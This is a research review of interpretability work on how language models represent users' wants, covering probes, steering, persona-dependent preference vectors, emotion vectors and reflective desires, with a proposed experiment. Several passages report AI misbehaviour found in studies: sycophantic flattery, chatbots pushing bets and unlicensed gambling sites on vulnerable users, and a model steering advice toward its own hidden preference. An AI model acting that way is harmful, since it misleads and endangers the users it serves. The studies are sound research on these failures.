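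A medical study suggests that steering may not close the gap on harder tasks. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 patient cases that doctors had labelled as hazardous or harmless. A probe ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time, but the model's replies flagged only 45% of the hazards. The most effective steering corrected 24% of the missed hazards but made the model miss 6% of those it had caught.

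This gap may be smaller than it looks. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that distinguished only these two sources would rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

A more general objection is that a probe may find information that is easy to read while the model's behaviour depends on some other, less accurate representation. Weak steering would then mean that the probe had found the wrong representation, not that the model had failed to act on what it knew. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) replies that the gap also appears when models state their beliefs in words, which doesn't depend on a probe. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then chose that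 direction anyway.

### What models assume people are seeking

Chatbots often flatter users and agree with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues suspected that models do this because they assume users want reassurance. Before each reply, they asked models to give their three best guesses about the user, with a probability for each. One message came from someone who felt hurt that a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding. Llama-3.3-70B gave a 50% probability that the user was hurt and seeking validation, 30% that they wanted an explanation, and 20% that they were angry and wanted empathy.

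The researchers collected guesses like these for 500 messages from each of several datasets. Three were about personal problems, including one of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the guesses for all three, appearing in 12% to 16% of the guesses. On the Reddit posts, the phrase appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The word "validation" appeared in about a quarter of the guesses about personal problems but only 2% of those about ordinary chatbot conversations.

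However, the models assumed that people wanted information as well as validation. Cheng and colleagues also had them score each user from 0 to 1 on nine separate assumptions. For the Reddit posts, the average score was 0.73 for seeking validation and 0.76 for seeking information and guidance.

A model's stated assumption may have little to do with what shapes its reply, so Cheng and colleagues looked for the assumptions in the activations of two Llama models. They trained linear probes on about 10,000 messages to predict the scores that the language models had given. On new messages, the probes for the larger Llama ranked a high-scoring message above a low-scoring one 81% to 85% of the time. They compared messages only within each dataset, so a probe couldn't succeed just by telling a Reddit post from a trivia question. A probe could still rely on emotional wording, and the researchers acknowledge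 that the directions their probes learned may reflect features of the language that accompany an assumption.

### Steering the assumption

Cheng and colleagues used the probes' weights to steer the models as they answered requests for personal advice. Steering towards "seeking emotional support" made the replies steadily more validating for all seven versions of the probe across the two models. Steering towards "seeking information and guidance" made the replies less validating and the models slightly less likely to accept a flawed premise in the user's question.

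Steering an assumption lowered reply quality less than steering sycophancy directly. When the researchers steered with probes trained to detect sycophantic replies, a separate model's ratings of reply quality fell by more than 50% in the worst case. The largest fall with the assumption probes was about 10%.

The researchers had predicted that a model would be more straightforward with a user who wanted objectivity, but steering towards "seeking objectivity" made its replies vaguer and more hedged. They suggest this happened because less objective replies are more opinionated and therefore more direct. If so, steering with this vector may have changed the style of the replies more than the model's representation of the user.

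Cheng and colleagues also asked the steered models to state their assumptions again. The statements shifted consistently in the expected direction for only 17 of 27 probes on the larger Llama and 15 of 36 on the smaller one. Many of the steering vectors could therefore have changed the replies without changing what the model took the user to want.

A model that assumes someone wants validation doesn't always provide it. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use AI. One copy's documents said that most users want to exploit others. That copy was more likely than the other copies to assume that users were seeking validation, yet it gave the least sycophantic replies. When a user said they didn't feel like helping their husband negotiate a car repair, this copy described them as using the task for "emotional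 leverage", while the original model described them as feeling unappreciated.

The same copy saw bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. It was also the most likely to help with requests that really were malicious. How an assumed aim affects a reply depends on how the model tends to treat people with that aim.

### What people expect from an AI

Models could be right that people who write this way want reassurance. Cheng and colleagues tested this by asking crowdworkers about questions such as "This headache is probably nothing, right?" One group judged whether the person asking was mainly seeking information, reassurance or emotional support. Another group imagined asking an AI system the question and said which of the three they would mainly expect.

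The researchers used 48 questions written to hint at a wish for reassurance and 50 Reddit posts:

| Questions | Chose reassurance or emotional support when judging the asker | Chose it when imagining asking an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written to seek reassurance | 94% | 58% |
| Reddit posts | 68% | 54% |

For the first set, the share who chose information rose from 6% to 42%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned what people want from each other but don't adjust for the different things people want from an AI.

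The two groups answered different questions. Someone might expect information from an AI because they think it is bad at comforting people, even if they want comfort. A second experiment avoided much of this problem by showing annotators messages from all the datasets and describing each one either as "a message" or as "a user message to an AI". The annotators again thought people wanted more information and practical help from the AI.

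Even among people who imagined asking an AI, more than half chose reassurance or emotional support. A model that predicted these goals would therefore be right more often than not about these particular questions, but it would mistakenly treat nearly everyone who asks them alike.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again, although it left them less inclined to repair the relationship. People may say they expect objectivity from an AI and still prefer being told they are right, and neither what they say nor what they prefer shows what they would want on reflection.

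### Two ways to fail a user

The failures in the two main studies call for different remedies. In Kwon's study, the probe shows that the user wants recognition but the reply offers feedback, so comparing the two exposes the problem. Developers could then train the model to act on what it already represents. If a model wrongly assumes that a user wants validation and provides it, the probe and the reply match, so only evidence about the user can reveal the mistake. Training the model to follow its representation more closely would then make the reply worse.

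The studies are less contradictory than they first appear. Kwon's messages always contained a clue to the user's aim, whereas the right answer to Cheng and colleagues' questions depends partly on whom the person thinks they are asking. The models also gave too much feedback to people sharing their work and too much reassurance to people describing their problems, so making a model warmer or blunter in every situation would fix one failure and worsen the other.

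Neither study had an independent record of what a real user wanted. Kwon chose each user's aim before writing the message, so the correct labels were known in advance. This let Kwon keep the final words identical and score the probe without anyone guessing the right answer. But these users are fictional and have only the wants Kwon gave them. A score of 95% on implied aims means the model usually interprets a message as Kwon intended. A real person who mentions a birthday present for their mother might want to know whether the paint is safe for birds, or might want praise and a couple of suggestions.

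The probe also correctly classified all 23 of a set of less formulaic messages, such as one in which a user celebrates six months of sobriety, but Kwon had written these too. Cheng and colleagues used many messages from real people, but their labels came from language models and their comparisons from crowdworkers who had not written the messages. The hard case, in which real people send similar messages but want different things, therefore remains untested.

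## Do models represent wants in a form shared across people?

Kwon's probe for whether a user wants recognition or an evaluation doesn't show whether the same user wants a holiday. Probes like this need new examples for every new want. Reading desires would be much easier if models had a general code for "this is wanted" that applied to any person and anything they might want. Researchers could learn to read the code in cases that are easy to check, then use it to read the desires of people whose wants they don't know.

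The easiest preferences to check are the model's own. When offered pairs of tasks, a chatbot reliably picks some kinds over others, and in that limited sense it has preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal representation of these preferences, then tested whether it still tracked the model's choices when the model played characters with very different tastes.

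### From choices to a preference vector

The team used two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected thousands of tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests, and repeatedly asked each model to choose one of two tasks and complete it. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number for how strongly the model favours it:

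probability of choosing A over B = Φ(utility of A - utility of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have the same utility, the model should choose each half the time. If one task's utility is higher by 1, the model should choose it 84% of the time, and if higher by 2, 98% of the time. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the Gemma experiments, used about 15 comparisons per task. Utilities from repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

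Next, the team showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from an activation at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues call the probe's direction the preference vector.

These scores alone don't show that the vector represents preference. Gemma often chooses maths problems, so a probe that only detected maths would predict many of its choices. The earlier write-up checked for this by leaving one topic at a time out of the training data. On the omitted topics, the probe's correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.35 for a probe that used a small text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers summarising its content.

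### "You adore cheese"

A stronger test changes what the model prefers while keeping the task the same. The team told Gemma "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" and measured how much its choices and the probe's scores changed. For tasks about the subject named in the prompt, the two changes had a correlation of 0.95 across eight subjects that the team had chosen as new to the probe.

The team then tested conflicting preferences. For example, they told the model that it loved cheese but found maths tedious, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88, even though the prompts didn't specify which preference should take priority. In the subtlest version, the team gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, from a fascination with a subject to a dislike of it. Among 50 tasks, the one about that subject had the largest change in probe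 score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions of the sentence named the subject, so matching words can't explain this result.

The team also gave the models an evil persona, Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The probe scored harmless requests above harmful ones by default, but the order reversed when Gemma played Kross. A probe trained on a text encoder's output to predict the same utilities did not show this reversal, even though the encoder also received the persona prompt.

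The gap between harmful and harmless requests clearly reversed only in Gemma, and only when the team read the activations at the end of text placed in the model's own turn. The gap shrank without reversing at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen.

### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the vector affects Gemma's choices by adding it at the words of one task and subtracting it at the words of the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 at the strongest negative setting to about 0.99 at the strongest positive one. Steering only one task had about half this effect.

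The same vector, trained on the Assistant's choices, also controlled the choices of every persona tested. It could make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which counts against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

On open-ended questions, adding the vector made Kross's replies more evil. A judge's average rating of them rose from 3.1 to 4.9, while its average rating of the Assistant's replies stayed at about 1, the lowest score. This is consistent with the vector's meaning depending on who is speaking. But without steering, Gemma sometimes refused to play Kross, so part of the increase may come from the model staying in character.

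In a pilot on Qwen with ten pairs of tasks, however, steering moved the choice by at most 0.06 at the standard strength, even though the probe read Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. When the team removed the vector from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice 98% to 99% of the time, and removing a random direction changed more choices. Gemma can evidently make its choices without the vector, even though the vector can control them.

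### Predicting someone with opposite tastes

If the vector is a general code for "wanted", a probe trained on the Assistant should also predict what Kross chooses. Gilg and colleagues measured Kross's utilities, then applied the Assistant's probe to Gemma's activations while the model played Kross. The probe's predictions correlated with Kross's utilities at +0.24, whereas the Assistant's utilities correlated with Kross's at -0.15.

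A probe that ignored the persona and always tracked the Assistant's preferences would score about -0.15 for Kross. The positive score therefore suggests that when Gemma plays Kross, its activations shift along the Assistant's vector towards what Kross likes. Testing a persona with tastes similar to the Assistant's would not show this, because a probe that ignored the persona would score well there too.

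The transfer is weak, however. By squared correlation, the probe's predictions account for about 6% of the variation for Kross and 75% for the Assistant. The baseline is also imperfect, because the probe's errors about the Assistant could happen to favour tasks that Kross likes. A stricter baseline would be the probe's predictions for the same tasks without the persona prompt.

The probe beat the equivalent baseline in all 42 pairings of the Assistant and six personas, with an average correlation of about 0.44. But when a probe trained on one persona made predictions about another, its predictions usually resembled the first persona's tastes more than the second's. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71. A probe trained on a single character therefore seems to learn that character's own tastes along with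 whatever the characters share.

Probes gave mixed results on characters that developers train into a model's weights. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B beat the baseline on all eleven versions of the model that other researchers had trained to have different characters. But when Gilg and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe had a correlation of -0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's preferences.

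The earlier write-up, which used a slightly different probe, found a correlation of -0.16 for Kross. The claim has also become more modest. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas", whereas the October 2026 version says that some preference information transfers.

### Whose feeling is it?

A shared representation of wants is only useful for reading a person's wants if the model also tracks whose wants they are. The clearest evidence on whether models do this is about feelings, and comes from emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues used short stories to find in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

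These vectors don't always represent the speaker's feelings. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the team raised the dose in the prompt from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active on the user's words. The user wasn't terrified, so the vector apparently reflected the model's assessment of the situation.

To separate the holders, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI, with an emotion chosen at random for each. They then built four sets of vectors:

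| Whose emotion | Activations from the human's turns | Activations from the AI's turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The human's | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The AI's | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two sets of present-speaker vectors were very similar to each other, as were the two sets of other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were almost unrelated to the other-speaker vectors. The model therefore seems to represent "the present speaker is angry" and "the other speaker is angry", with no separate representations for an angry user or an angry Assistant. The same pattern appeared with the speakers renamed "Person 1" and "Person 2".

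So these vectors bind a feeling to a role in the conversation, much as beliefs were bound to "the second character" in the lookback experiments. A researcher would need the other-speaker vector to read a user's anger while the Assistant is replying, but the same vector would read the Assistant's anger if applied to the user's own message. The other-speaker vectors also seem to include how the present speaker might react, not just what the other speaker feels.

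For people who are only mentioned, the model appears to retrieve an emotion when it becomes relevant. In texts where two friends felt different emotions, a later word such as "her" reactivated the right person's emotion in the model's later layers. A classifier meant to detect a constant signal of what a character feels, including hidden feelings, did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content.

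Two replications in open models support part of this work. Hollowell (2026, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*) and van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*) both found that emotion vectors line up from negative to positive much as people rate the emotions. The second dimension, emotional intensity, was less reliable. These results concern how emotions relate to each other rather than who has them.

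Research on pain more directly addresses whose feeling a model represents. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) found a direction in 25 open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. This direction was more active when a user insulted or manipulated the model than when the user described their own suffering. Directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. The researchers measured activity just before the model replied, so they could not tell whether the direction represents the model's pain or that of whoever is about to speak.

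Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, retested this on three of the models and found that most of the direction is shared across people. A direction built from sentences about someone else's pain had a cosine similarity of 0.63 to 0.73 with one built from first-person sentences, although first-person pain moved activations about twice as far along the original direction. Ferrara also aimed the same insults at the assistant, a coworker or the user. Insults to the assistant had the largest effect only in some early and middle layers, and by the last layer insults to the coworker or the user had a larger effect. A researcher who read only one layer could easily be wrong about whose pain the direction tracks.

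### An agent's goal

Wants include goals that an agent pursues over many steps, as well as preferences between tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moves through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before each move.

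The researchers trained probes to predict what was in each square. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network was right about 76% of the time and a linear probe 39%, so a linear probe could not extract most of the information. The network often marked several squares around the true goal, but its best guess was less than two squares away on average, even on the largest grids.

Reasoning changed what the probes could find:

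| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
| The agent's next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Guessing the next move at random would succeed 25% of the time. Longer plans were much harder to decode. The best probe for the first five moves, which used activations from before the reasoning, got all five right in 7.3% of cases. After reasoning, the model seems to represent more about what to do next and less about its final destination, so whether a probe finds a goal can depend on when the activations are read.

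Of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% were right on the map decoded from the model's activations. The agent may often have been heading for the goal with a mistaken idea of where it was.

But a model could represent where the goal is on the grid without representing the goal as wanted. When the researchers added a useless key to one of two equally short routes, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. A probe trained to find the goal square would not reveal that the key also attracted the agent. There is also little evidence that the model uses the information the probes read. Patching activations changed the agent's moves only when the researchers patched all the layers at once, at certain words.

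### The missing test

Nearly all these wants belong to the character the model is playing. Gemma is prompted with "You are Damien Kross", so Kross's preferences guide Gemma's next choice just as the Assistant's do. If a model simulates many characters, as in the persona selection model, the preference vector could represent only what the current character wants.

No published study appears to have tested whether the preference vector, or any similar direction, also represents the wants of a user or of a third person described in the text. *CoSToM* (2026) uses a second copy of a model to decode the beliefs, desires and intentions of people in a dialogue from activations. But it doesn't test whether the model represents different people's desires along the same direction, or whether that direction also represents the model's own preferences.

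The closest experiment gives some reason for pessimism. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models describe visits to two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They steered each model towards a pleasant or unpleasant state while it processed the visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would choose. In five of the seven models, pleasant steering clearly made the model favour that zone, even when the text was identical.

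The researchers then rewrote the visits so that a woman called Maya made them. In the three models they tested, steering Maya's visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits. It also shifted the model's prediction of what Sam would choose, though Sam had never been to either zone and had no reason to prefer one. The pleasantness seems to have become a property of the place, whoever was choosing.

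Who held the want did make some difference when Maya and the model both visited the zones in the same conversation. The model's prediction of Maya's choice moved more when the researchers steered her visits than when they steered the model's, and the model's own choice moved somewhat more when they steered its own visits.

Another risk is that a probe meant to detect the user's preferences will detect the model's instead. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a user's stated view matched the model's own position. On questions of public policy, the model Ministral almost always sided with the user in its replies, but a probe could still identify Ministral's own position 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%.

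A small change to Gilg and colleagues' cheese test would address the gap. The prompt could say "You hate cheese, but Priya adores it", and the model could choose a present for Priya in one version and a task for itself in another. If the vector's reading for cheese were high when the model chose for Priya and low when it chose for itself, that would be good evidence for a shared code that the model can attach to different people. If the reading were low in both versions, the vector would be tracking the model's own tastes, and applying it to a user's request would measure only how much the model likes the request.

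## Do models separate what a person asks for from what they would want on reflection?

Suppose a man called Owen tells a chatbot that he is trying to stop gambling. An hour later, in the same conversation, he asks for help betting £50 on that evening's football match. We can describe what he wants at four levels:

| Level | Meaning | Owen's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated request | What he literally asks for | Help placing a £50 bet |
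| Immediate aim | What he wants from this reply | A team to back and a site that will take the bet |
| Further goal | What he hopes the bet will achieve | Winning back last week's losses |
| Reflective want | What he would endorse wanting after informed, unhurried thought | Probably to stop gambling |

We can say only what the person would probably want on reflection, because someone who is trying to stop gambling might think it over and decide that a small bet now and then is fine.

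Freeman News' *I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling* (2025) describes how a CNET journalist asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sports betting advice, then asked a question that mentioned problem gambling, then asked for betting advice again. Both chatbots recommended bets without acknowledging the question about problem gambling. Yumei He, a management scientist at Tulane University, suggested that the models had given the first request more weight than the question that followed it. We can't tell from the replies alone whether the models failed to represent a gambling problem or represented it but didn't use it.

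Some people formally record their wish not to gamble by joining a self-exclusion scheme, which requires gambling companies to turn them away. In *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, Peigné and Portocarrero (2026) tested seven chatbots in ten European countries and found that Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok promoted unlicensed gambling sites and ways to get around these schemes.

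Anthropic's guidance for Claude divides wants more finely. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, a document that Anthropic uses in training, ask Claude to pay attention to three kinds:

- immediate desires, or what the user wants from this interaction
- final goals, or the deeper motives behind the request
- background desiderata, or standards the reply should meet even if the user would never think to mention them

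For Owen, the background desiderata might include a betting site that is legal where he lives. The constitution lists the user's autonomy and long-term wellbeing separately. Its closest equivalent to the reflective want is its standard for acceptable dependence on Claude, which is whether the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude that way. It also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. These are Anthropic's intentions for Claude, so they aren't evidence of what Claude represents.

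### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguished desires to do something (first-order) from desires to have a desire (second-order). For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a second-order volition when the person wants the desire to be the one that moves them to act, as an addict who hates being addicted wants the desire to stay clean to do.

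Frankfurt describes three addicts who crave the same drug. The unwilling addict wants to resist the craving, the willing addict is delighted to have it, and the "wanton" addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. Three gamblers who differed in the same way might all send a chatbot the same request for a betting tip.

A second-order volition is an attitude a person already has, so Owen can report his, but it may differ from what he would want on reflection. Pomona College lecture notes on Frankfurt's paper raise the question of whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants. Someone with a strict upbringing might wish they didn't want to dance, then decide years later that this wish was the problem. The notes also raise the question of why we should stop at the second order, since people can also have desires about their second-order desires.

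### Advice from a better-informed self

Another tradition defines what is good for a person by what they would want if they were fully informed, because getting what they actually want may not benefit them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible.

A fully informed person, however, has different needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know and not want to look. A LessWrong essay co-written by the forum user crazy88 uses this example to explain why several philosophers came to treat the informed self as an advisor. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Peter Railton's 1986 version. Railton imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete knowledge of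 themselves and their circumstances and reasons flawlessly about how to reach their ends. For Railton, A's good is what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" in A's real situation. Owen's A+ might feel no urge to bet, but could still advise Owen to give his bank card to his sister.

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. One objection is that a person's outlook changes, so a fully informed Owen at 30 and a fully informed Owen at 60 may give conflicting advice, and it is unclear which advice should count.

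Two more objections concern how the advisor becomes informed. Sobel argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. The advisor would therefore have to live each life, forget it before living the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life may be too different from living it for the advisor to judge it well, and the process might drive the advisor insane. Finally, an advisor used to a nearly perfect life might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

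The philosopher David Enoch has a more basic objection. Repairing a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if a person's desires determine what is good for them, there seems to be no independent fact for improved desires to match. Sobel replies that information lets people respond to what an option would be like. A careful ice cream taster cleans their palate between flavours for the same reason, and nobody has to know in advance which flavour they should prefer.

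### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, developed a similar idea as a goal for a future superintelligent AI, which would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In a simpler case with one person, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's terms, is to have box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

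A person's volition can also leave out desires they don't want to have. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, asks what people would want if they also had better self-control, which Owen seems to lack.

Yudkowsky describes three features that make a volition harder to act on. "Distance" is how difficult it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Owen's wish to stop gambling may be very close, since reminding him of what he said an hour ago might be enough to make him see it. "Spread" is how unpredictable the volition is. "Muddle" is how much it contradicts itself. Owen's volition would be muddled if he would regret placing the bet but also resent anyone who talked him out of it.

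Yudkowsky thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept the friend's answer. By this standard, an AI helping Owen could remind him of his plan to stop, but it could not use what a wiser Owen might think as a reason to override him.

We have to infer a person's volition from other facts about them because, as Yudkowsky points out, nobody has a "little display" on the back of their neck that shows it. Interpretability researchers could look for signs that a language model makes this inference or has stored the result.

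### What the evidence reaches

The closest evidence from inside models concerns what people want as they write. Kwon's probes distinguished users who wanted recognition for work they shared from those who wanted an evaluation, even when the users only implied it. A similar probe might detect that Owen wants a tip and not sympathy. But a contented gambler also wants a tip, so the probe would not show whether Owen endorses wanting one.

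Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) studied wellbeing in general in an older paper, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*. They used pairs of short scenarios, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one with bristles that hurt. They put each pair into a prompt in both orders, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. This step needed labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "more pleasant".

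This single direction worked best in OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, where it identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time. BERT-large, an older model trained on the labelled examples, scored 74.6%. Information about wellbeing was therefore easy to find in text-embedding-ada-002, which nobody had trained for this task, although words such as "soft" and "hurt" may explain part of the score.

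The labels represented the judgement of a typical person from the United States, so the direction can't show what Owen himself would want. It also measures pleasantness, and giving up gambling may be unpleasant for months even if Owen fully endorses quitting.

Other researchers have studied how models weigh the present against the future. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that two reasoning models chose later options when prompts were future-oriented, but only partly adapted their choices to different people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) looks inside Qwen3-4B for the model's own time preferences, not a user's. Long-term wants can also differ from what a person would want on reflection, since a workaholic may, on reflection, wish they cared less about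 their pension and more about this weekend.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested whether a model keeps supporting a user's long-term goal under pressure. They created 250 scenarios in which the user's immediate preference conflicts with that goal. For example, a user might enjoy extreme workouts that could lead to injury. One copy of Qwen3-235B defended the goal, while another played the user and argued for the preference over ten rounds. A separate model judged whether each reply served the preference or the goal.

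The replies increasingly sided with the immediate preference. The effect of each round was 0.35 in log-odds, which means the odds of siding with the preference were multiplied by

e^0.35 = 1.42

or about 42% higher with each round. When the simulated user drew on personal experience in their arguments, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with generic arguments. Giving the model a profile of the user without such arguments made no clear difference.

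The scenarios stated the long-term goal, so this experiment tested whether the model would keep to it, not whether the model could infer the goal. Giving way to the user isn't always a mistake. By Yudkowsky's standard for friends, a real person who has heard the case for the goal ten times and still disagrees may have settled what they really want. Here, though, the users were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance which want was genuine.

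A product's purpose sometimes suggests what its users would endorse. *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow* (2026) tested an AI coach for people recovering from substance use. The part of the coach that helps users analyse their behaviour handled 8 of 18 risky messages appropriately, while the part that helps them find solutions did so for 19 of 21.

Some of the messages tested whether the coach would encourage the behaviour it was meant to help users change. The first part failed three of four such tests, and the second failed two of seven. When a user wrote that their faith made it feel morally right to use cannabis for anxiety, the coach replied that this made a lot of sense. As with the betting advice, the reply alone doesn't show whether the coach still represented its users' reasons for using it.

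### Is there anything to find?

Owen has an age whether or not he mentions it, but he may have no reflective want until he reflects. If he has never considered whether he should gamble, his messages can't reveal his verdict, because he hasn't reached one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that people rarely have ready-made preferences and, in new situations, often form them by thinking.

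The answer also depends on when he reflects. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures reflective endorsement with the formula

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

Here τ is the course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at a later time T, and D is high if, looking back, the person would have preferred an available alternative. Suppose Owen places the bet and wins. D may be low at midnight but high a year later if the win drew him back into gambling. The paper leaves open how researchers should measure or infer D.

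Training may also do little to make a model represent what people would want on reflection. If someone believes that a glass of bleach contains water, an accurate prediction is that they will drink it. Similarly, the most accurate prediction of Owen's next message may be that he will bet. Developers who reward users' immediate approval add little pressure for the model to look further ahead. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes rewarding later outcomes instead, such as reduced regret.

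A model might therefore work out what Owen would want on reflection only when someone asks about it. It could still do this well, just as models can use lookbacks to work out what a character believes when a question requires it. But a probe applied to an ordinary request for a bet would find only separate facts, such as Owen's losses and his attempt to stop, because the model would not yet have drawn a conclusion from them.

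There is a good case that models do separate the two, because human writing is full of regret, advice and second thoughts. Memoirs of addiction, advice columns and New Year's resolutions all describe people who want one thing and endorse another. *On the limits of idealized values* points out that people often ask what they would think if they understood a situation better or weren't blinded by emotion.

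Andreas's argument about prediction applies here too. It's easier to predict how a gambler's diary continues after a bet if you know whether the gambler wishes they didn't want to bet. A gambler who wishes the urge would go away is more likely to write about shame, while one who is happy to have it is more likely to write about the next match. By predicting text like this, models could learn a general distinction between wanting something and endorsing that desire, even if they couldn't reliably predict what Owen would decide after a month of thought.

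### An experiment on endorsement

No published study appears to have tested whether a model represents a user's endorsement of their own request. A suitable experiment would use pairs of conversations that end with the same request, such as "Help me put £50 on tonight's match." Earlier in the conversation, one user would say:

"Raj and I both bet. He's happy to carry on, and I'm trying to stop."

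The other would say:

"Raj and I both bet. He's trying to stop, and I'm happy to carry on."

Both users want to bet tonight, so a probe that detects only the present want can't tell them apart. A classifier that counts single words can't either, because the two messages contain the same words. Pairs of words such as "I'm trying" would still distinguish the messages, so the researchers would need many phrasings, including indirect ones. For example, a user might mention giving their sister their bank card to stop themselves from betting. Both groups should also include cheerful and gloomy people, so that the probe can't rely on mood.

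The researchers would train the probe on some domains, such as gambling and smoking, and test it on others, such as overspending and late-night gaming. A text classifier trained and tested on the same domains would serve as the baseline.

The probe might also detect the model's own disapproval of gambling. *Advising or Convincing?* gives an example of how a model's opinion can affect its advice. A model privately prefers one of two programming tools, and the user leans towards the other. It writes a flawless argument for the user's choice on request, but argues for its own when the user wants help deciding. To separate endorsement from the model's opinion, the experiment should include requests that the model is likely to approve of:

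| Request | User endorses the want | User doesn't endorse the want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help placing a bet | Enjoys betting and is happy to carry on | Is trying to stop betting |
| Help volunteering for the school fair | Enjoys volunteering and is happy to carry on | Is trying to stop saying yes to everything |

A probe for the model's disapproval would distinguish the two rows, whereas a probe for the user's endorsement would distinguish the two columns.

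Patching could then test whether the model uses the information. The researchers would take activations from a conversation in which someone trying to quit smoking asks where to buy cigarettes, and copy them into the conversation with the contented gambler, at the end of the request. If the activations represent "the user doesn't endorse this request", the reply should include a question about whether the gambler really wants to bet, although neither conversation mentions giving up betting. If they represent only the topic, the reply should mention smoking. If they contain nothing relevant, the reply should help with the bet as before.

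A patch that only made the model more cautious could also cause it to question the bet. To check for this, the researchers would repeat the patch with activations from a contented smoker's request, which the model answers with a health warning. That patch should not make the model question whether the gambler wants to bet.

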